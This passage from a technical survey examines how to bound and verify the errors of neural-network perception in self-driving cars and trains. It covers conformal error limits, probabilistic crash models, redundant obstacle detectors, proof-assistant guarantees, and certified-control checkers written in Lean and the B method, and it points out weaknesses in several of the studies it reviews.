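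Errors at successive moments are related, so Geng and colleagues treat a whole trip as one observation. They divide the system's possible states into regions, because a camera or laser scanner may be much less accurate in some places than in others. In each region, they record the largest error of every trip and apply the conformal ranking. They split the total α of 5% among the regions. They use one set of trips to choose the regions and another to set the error limits, because limits measured on the first set could be too small.

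The method was tested on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. The comparison method sets a separate error limit for each time step instead of for each region.

| | Mountain Car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera, with blurred images | Lidar |
| Trips used for regions, limits and testing | 500, 1,500 and 2,000 | 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 |
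| Total size of the calculated ranges, by region | 4.36 | 2.456 m² |
| Total size, by time step | 5.51 | 2.469 m² |
| Test trips within the limits, by region | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Test trips within the limits, by time step | 94.2% | 94.6% |

Smaller ranges are better because they rule out more unsafe states. Regions helped considerably in Mountain Car, though the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. For the racing car, they made little difference to the total size and increased the guaranteed distance from the wall by about 1 cm, to 21 cm.

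A 95% guarantee per trip is far too weak for a road car, and stronger guarantees need much more data. With seven regions and 1,500 trips, the total α cannot go below 7/1,501, or about 0.5%, so these data could not support a claim that errors stay within the limits on 999 of 1,000 trips.

#### The probability of a crash

A detector that sometimes misses an obstacle may still see it in time to stop. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, calculate limits on the probability that an emergency braking system avoids a collision. Their method has four steps:

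1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and measure the detection rate in each bin.
2. They replace each rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. They make the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true average rates at once with the chosen confidence.
3. They widen the intervals again to allow for changes within a bin.
4. A program called PRISM combines the intervals with a model of the car and calculates the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision.

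Cleaveland and colleagues' test with an artificial detector shows why the third step is necessary. The detector's success rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. With enough data, the interval for a single bin covering those distances would shrink towards the average, about 50%, and exclude the true rates at 30 and 40 metres. They estimate the change within each bin by fitting a smooth curve to all the data. Their guarantee assumes that the true rate changes no more within a bin than the curve does.

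They also tested the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 measurements from 500 approaches at 6 m/s. In a further 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 m/s and had to brake by itself, and it crashed in 330 of them. The calculated range contained the measured safety probability for every bin width they tried. Models that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never contained it, and models without the third step did so only for narrow bins.

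The experiment tested whether the calculation would detect a plainly unsafe car. A model that overestimated the safety probability could have led engineers to approve the system. The Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent measurements, but each approach supplied about 360 measurements of the same car, so the intervals are probably too narrow, even though they were wide enough in this experiment.

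#### A new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a model still applies in a different place. They collect new data there, calculate a probability distribution for the new error rates, and then calculate how much of that distribution lies inside the model's old intervals.

Suppose the old model allows a miss rate between 2% and 5%, and the new data give an 80% probability that the rate is still in that range. If the old model guarantees a safe trip with probability 0.99, engineers can have 80% confidence that this guarantee applies in the new environment. Peper and colleagues report that the check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones in a synthetic navigation task and in Mountain Car. Engineers can run the check only after collecting labelled data from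 the new environment.

### Multiplying the failure rates of several detectors

Demonstrating a very low failure rate requires an enormous sample, so engineers often combine several detectors and multiply their failure rates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses this approach for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. Each train has three detection modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does.

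In one example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels in a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and all three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³. With two obstacles or badly degraded images a day, this gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses an hour. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour, almost 300 times higher.

The result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If all six channels missed the same 4% of obstacles, there would be a dangerous miss every 300 hours, about ten million times as often as calculated. The tolerable rate allows all six to miss at most about one obstacle in 800,000. By the zero-failure formula, confirming this directly with 95% confidence would require about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss.

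Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence between the two channels in a module. For each image, software identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and a χ² test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. This is indirect evidence at best, because two channels could use different parts of an obstacle to detect it and still both miss dark obstacles at night. Counting joint misses would be more direct. In 10,000 images of obstacles, two independent channels with a 4% miss rate should both fail on about 16, and a much larger number would reveal a shared weakness. But no practical test could check a joint failure rate of 0.0016³ for all six channels.

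Fog, snow and sandstorms affect every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect a blank or noisy image and trigger an emergency stop. That seems plausible for dense fog, but lighter fog might hide an obstacle without making the image look defective. They also note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, so they rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows the analysis to include errors left over from machine learning.

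To look for kinds of obstacle that the network never recognises, they propose dividing the images it does recognise into classes and drawing test images until every class has appeared. They consider this more promising than estimating a tiny error rate by counting failures. But a kind of obstacle that makes up a share p of the total is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the same as the zero-failure formula, so ruling out such a kind takes as many images as ruling out an error rate of p.

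### What a proof assistant can check

The bounds in this section are mathematical theorems, so a proof assistant can check them. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, did this for small image classifiers in Rocq. Their system, MLCert, imports a network trained in TensorFlow and produces a theorem about its accuracy on new images. For m independent test images, the theorem limits the probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε to

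exp(−2ε²m).

MLCert can also use the training images, but the theorem then has to allow for every network that training could have selected. This multiplies the limit by the number of possible settings of the weights. One of the networks had 15,944 bits of parameters and therefore 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴ possible settings.

Bagnall and Stewart trained two networks with ten hidden neurons on 240,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 40,000 more. The guarantees in the table allow a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

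| Precision of the weights | Measured test accuracy | Guaranteed from test images | Guaranteed from training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.6% | 91% | 77% |
| 16 bits | 95.7% | 94% | 53% |

The guarantee from training images would be impractical for a large detector. With ten million 32-bit weights, bringing ε down to 0.01 would take about a trillion training images. The guarantee from test images doesn't depend on the network's size, but it is weak for rare failures. With no errors in 40,000 images, MLCert's formula would give an upper bound of 1.6% on the error rate, while the zero-failure formula gives 0.05% at the same confidence.

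Rocq checked the reasoning behind these guarantees, except for a few textbook results and numerical operations that Bagnall and Stewart took as axioms. An unverified script measured the network's accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the images are drawn independently from the same distribution as those the network will process in operation. Bagnall and Stewart warn that tampering with the data or a change in the distribution would invalidate the guarantees.

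#### Infinite families of predictors

Multiplying by the number of possible networks works only if that number is finite. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound in Lean that also covers infinite families. Rademacher complexity measures how closely some member of a family can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the data. The bound is looser for families that match them more closely, because they can also fit accidental patterns in a sample.

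The worked examples are linear predictors, which are much simpler than detectors. When the inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1 and the sample size is 10,000, the theorem limits the gap between a predictor's average output on the sample and its true average to about 0.045, with 95% confidence. The bound holds for all the predictors at once, so it still applies if someone chooses one after seeing the data.

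The formal proof exposed conditions that textbooks usually leave implicit. For an infinite family, the largest error may not have a well-defined probability without extra assumptions, and Sonoda and colleagues had to work out which ones were sufficient. The project took more than two years of mostly manual work. In early 2026 another group released a larger Lean library of learning theory, produced with AI assistance, so the mathematics is becoming easier to formalise.

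#### The sampling assumption

A proof assistant can check what follows from independent sampling, but not whether a company sampled independently. Sonoda and colleagues define a sample as n separate draws from one distribution, so independence is part of the definition rather than a listed premise. This is convenient for mathematicians, but an engineer who reads only the theorem's premises could overlook the independence assumption.

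*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) proves the algebraic core of a conformal guarantee in Lean and includes exchangeability as a named hypothesis, which makes the assumption easier to find. The paper lists which claims Lean checked and which are proved only on paper. It also warns that complete Lean proofs do not establish that the Lean statements match the paper's claims.

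A theorem about a pedestrian detector would assume that the test images and the next image from the road are exchangeable. Lean cannot check this assumption, because it depends on the road and on how the company chose its test drives. An auditor would have to examine the company's records, for example to see whether it drove at night, discarded blurred images or took hundreds of frames from the same street.

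## Checking the detector's output during operation

Testing a detector on sampled images can bound its average failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the box the detector has just produced is correct. Engineers can also use a small conventional program to accept or reject each output before the vehicle acts on it. Only this program needs a proof, and the proof requires no assumptions about the network.

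### Finding an answer and checking it

This design works when an answer is easier to check than to find. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) developed it for cars in *Certified Control* after rejecting a more familiar safeguard, a monitor with its own simple perception software. Such a monitor must be simple enough to verify, but it must also brake for real obstacles and ignore everything else. Snow makes this difficult because snowflakes reflect lidar pulses. A monitor that only counts nearby reflections may brake for snow or miss a motorcycle, and one that can tell snow from a motorcycle is probably too complex to verify.

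In certified control, the main software does the difficult work, using neural networks if necessary. It then sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings, so the main software can choose among them but can't alter them. Jackson and colleagues had not yet added these signatures to their lidar version.

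The lidar monitor lets the car continue only if the certificate passes three checks:

- Every reflection comes from at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The rows of reflections extend across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom.
- The gaps between neighbouring reflections stay below fixed limits.

A distant reflection shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way, and an obstacle larger than the gaps between beams would have blocked at least one. The main software cannot hide such an obstacle by leaving out its reflections, because this leaves a hole in the grid. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car. The monitor accepted certificates while confetti, standing in for snow, fell in front of the car. It rejected the certificate when they made the main software wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches.

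The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code meets its specification. They also used Z3, an automatic solver, to check a lemma about a single row of fewer than 100 points: if the row spans the lane and neighbouring points are at most δ apart, every stretch of the lane longer than δ contains a point.

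The paper extends the lemma from one row to the whole grid by hand, and this step contains a small error. Suppose rows may be 20 cm apart and points may lie up to 5 cm above or below their row. The paper concludes that no nearby obstacle can be both wider than the horizontal gap and taller than 25 cm. But if the points of the lower row are all 5 cm too low and those of the upper row are all 5 cm too high, the vertical gap is 30 cm, and an obstacle 28 cm tall fits inside it. The correct limit is 30 cm, which is the row spacing plus twice the deviation.

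### What a sound checker guarantees

A checker is sound if every output it accepts meets a stated condition. In the Lean theorem below, `Accepts x y` means that the checker accepts output `y` for sensor data `x`, and `Ok x y` is the condition.

```
theorem accepted_ok (sound : ∀ x y, Accepts x y → Ok x y) :
    ∀ (f : Data → Output) (x : Data), Accepts x (f x) → Ok x (f x) :=
  fun f x h => sound x (f x) h
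```

The theorem covers every function `f` from sensor data to outputs, including a badly trained network. Its proof applies soundness to the output `f x`. Engineers can therefore retrain the detector without redoing any proofs or rerunning a solver.

The condition `Ok` refers only to sensor data and outputs, so engineers need a separate physical premise to conclude that the road is clear. For the lidar monitor, this premise covers only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the gaps between beams. A thin pole or a cable can lie entirely within a gap, and if the network also misses it, the monitor lets the car drive on. The theorem is still true in this case, because the accepted certificate met every check.

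### The B method

In *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, Lecomte (2025) applies the same design to trains and writes the checker with the B method. In B, engineers use set theory and logic to specify what the program may do, then refine the specification in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into ordinary code. Each step produces proof obligations, statements that must be true for the new version to be consistent with the previous one. Software proves many of them automatically, and a person guides an interactive prover through the rest.

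Suppose a controller divides the path ahead into n sections and has to report how many of them the train may enter. The specification allows any number r from 0 to n for which sections 1 to r have all passed the checks. A refinement could contain this loop:

```
r := 0;
while r < n and passed(r + 1) do r := r + 1
```

The main proof obligations are as follows:

1. Before the loop starts, r is 0, so "sections 1 to r have all passed" is vacuously true.
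2. If that statement is true and section r + 1 passes, it is still true after r increases by 1.
3. The number n − r gets smaller on every pass and never drops below 0, so the loop ends.
4. The program examines section r + 1 only when r is less than n, so the section exists.

Proofs of all four show that the loop can return only results the specification allows. The specification doesn't require the train to move, so a controller that keeps it stationary with the single instruction `r := 0` would also satisfy it.

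In earlier work, Lecomte described controllers, approved by French authorities, for the sliding doors on station platforms. The controllers had a proved B model, which guarantees correct behaviour only as long as no component fails, so component failures need other safeguards. *Low Cost High Integrity Platform* (Lecomte, 2020) presents a combined hardware and software platform from the French company CLEARSY for running safety-critical programs, including ones written in B. Door controllers in São Paulo and Stockholm use its building blocks.

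### A controller that checks for free track

In Lecomte's 2025 study, a neural network proposes a path along the track, and the B controller checks the path against physical and geometric constraints. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, gives more detail about what appears to be the same project, which CLEARSY carried out for the International Union of Railways. The network was trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. The controller performs these checks:

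- Rails are visible along both sides of the path in an image from a second camera. The controller looks for edges only where the network has placed the rails.
- The two lines are 1,435 mm apart, the standard gauge, and remain parallel in curves.
- The turns and slopes are possible for a real track.

If the path passes the check, the controller calculates the distance to the end of the path. Otherwise it reports a distance of 0. The second camera also helps reveal a faulty or misaligned camera, because the path then won't match the rails in the other image.

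The safety property is that the reported distance is always shorter than the free track ahead. Henon derives it from four claims: an accepted path really is free track, the distance formulas are correct, the code implements them correctly, and the hardware runs the code correctly. B's proof obligations concern the third claim. Lecomte describes the work as a proof of concept for applying formal specification and proof to the controller. The proof of concept does not address the full certification process, and industrial use would require further work.

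The first claim depends on the physical premise that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train, which is false for some obstacles. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the middle of a straight, level track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands between the rails 50 metres ahead. The line of sight over the person's head reaches the ground about 115 metres from the train, so the person hides no ground beyond that. The hidden strip is widest at that point, where it extends about 0.58 metres to either side of the centre. Each rail is 0.72 metres from the centre, so both rails stay visible along their whole length.

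If the network draws its path straight through this person, the path can pass every check on the list, because none of them examines the space between the rails. The reported distance would then be too long, even though the code is correct. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety relies solely on the controller, but safety also relies on this premise. Henon notes that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. For example, a lidar check of the space between the rails could detect the person.

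Pixel errors also matter more at long range. If the rails appear 14.35 pixels apart at 100 metres, they appear about 7.2 pixels apart at 200 metres. An error of one pixel in either direction would then change the calculated distance from 200 metres to about 176 or 232 metres. To keep the safety property, the controller must allow for this error by reporting the shortest distance consistent with the image. Henon acknowledges that the cameras, which have no zoom, are inaccurate at long range.

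### A B model with the detector as events

B can also model a whole system, including a detector that makes mistakes. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach et al., 2024) models a train that drives itself through a small shunting yard, where it has to obey signals. The B model includes the signals, switches, obstacles and steering system, but no images or network weights. The detector appears only as events, such as detecting the correct signal, a false stop signal or a false permission to proceed. If it misses a signal, no detection event occurs.

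Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) describe their verification in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the final report of the same project. Using a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, they confirmed that the train never gets into a dangerous situation if it correctly recognises every signal, switch and obstacle and the course of the track before each move forward. This result holds for reduced versions of the model, for example with known signal positions. The full model has too many states to explore, so they simulated it.

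The verified statement assumes perfect perception, which no real detector provides. To see what happens without it, Gruteser and colleagues connected the model to YOLOv8, an object detector they had fine-tuned on railway signals. At each step, the software chose a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signal, ran the detector on it, and triggered the corresponding event in the model. Then either the surroundings changed or the train moved.

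The study tested two safeguards. The first, a safety shield, blocks actions that the formal model classifies as unsafe. In these tests, it used a map of the signals to ignore detections in the wrong places and to stop the train if the detector found no signal where the map showed one. The second, a version of certified control, used conventional image processing to check each detected signal. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each combination.

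| Safety shield | Signals checked | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 6.4 | 100% |
| No | All except stop signals | 6.1 | 100% |
| No | All | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Yes | None | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Yes | All | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The trains with perfect scores had neither safeguard and barely moved. In every run, the train stopped at the first false stop signal, before it came close enough to a real signal to recognise it. A free-track controller that rejected every path would also be safe but useless. Its designers therefore also need to measure whether it accepts good paths often enough, since this depends on the network and the track. In a related test by Jackson and colleagues, a checker for road markings rejected correct lane lines because the paint had faded or other cars hid them. Unnecessary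 stops on a road are also dangerous.

#### When a rejection causes danger

Checking every signal made the shielded train less safe. The share of runs without danger fell from 82.8% to 63.0%, a drop far too large to be due to chance in 500 runs. Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to correct detections that the checker had rejected. In some runs, the train recognised a permission signal, which then changed to stop. The detector recognised the change, but the checker rejected the new detection. The shield did not intervene because the train had already detected a signal at that position, so the train drove past the stop signal.

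Lecomte's controller stops the train when it rejects a path, but a train may continue after a sign checker rejects a stop signal. The soundness theorem applies only to accepted outputs, so engineers have to show separately that the vehicle stays safe after a rejection. Exempting stop signals from the check restored the share of safe runs to 80.4%, and the difference from 82.8% could be due to chance. Among the cases where the train made real progress, even the best had about one dangerous run in six. In earlier work on the model, the researchers had set a provisional target of at least 99.9% safe journeys.

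### How the sign checker works

*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) describes a checker for three shunting signs. Each sign shows two half-circles, whose angle is 0 degrees for "stop" and 45 or 90 degrees for the two signs that permit movement. The checker crops the image to the detector's bounding box and looks for two separate outlines of plausible size, with similar areas and angles. It accepts the sign if their angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

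Roßbach and Leuschel tested it with three sizes of YOLOv8 on generated images containing 74,935 signs.

| Detector | False detections before checking | After | Correct detections before checking | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| Small | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| Medium | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

The checker removed almost every false detection, but it also rejected between 9% and 19% of the correct ones. The paper understates this loss. It reports that recall, the share of signs found, fell from 0.71 to 0.66 for the nano detector, but it counts a sign as missed only if the detector did not report it at all. The nano detector's correct detections fell from 54% to 44% of all 74,935 signs.

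The paper shows a false detection that the checker accepted. The image met every condition for a stop sign without being one, so even a sound checker would have accepted it. Stricter tolerances would have excluded it but would probably also reject more real signs. Roßbach and Leuschel have not yet verified the program, and it relies on an image-processing library that nobody has formally verified. The near absence of false detections has therefore been observed in tests but not proved.

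The checker also can't examine a detection that the network never made. Roßbach and Leuschel suggest using prior knowledge of where signs should appear, as the shield does with its map. This works for signals because they stay in one place, but pedestrians' positions can't be mapped in advance.

### Correcting an output instead of rejecting it

Checkers that reject good outputs can stop a vehicle needlessly. Miao and colleagues correct the output instead of rejecting it. They use a perception contract in reverse to find every true state for which the contract allows the current output. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of those states.

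Suppose the contract allows a reported distance between 10% below and 5% above the true distance to the car ahead. If the detector reports 40 metres, the true distance is between 38.1 and 44.4 metres, and the controller uses 38.1. This is safe because braking hard enough for the shortest possible distance is also enough for any longer one.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays within its safe states if the detector always obeys the contract and the ranking of risks has this property. Their theorem therefore needs an assumption about the network, unlike the theorem for a sound checker. In their experiments, they used about 5,000 observations to train a second neural network to estimate the possible states, instead of calculating them from a proved contract. On new data, its estimates included the true state only 91.2% of the time. In the scenarios that the correction made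 safe, trips took on average just 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

Missed vehicles are harder to correct. If the contract allows the detector to miss a vehicle more than 60 metres away, a report of an empty road doesn't rule out a vehicle just beyond 60 metres, so the controller always has to drive as if one were there. If the contract allows misses at any distance, the car can never move, because there could always be a vehicle directly ahead.
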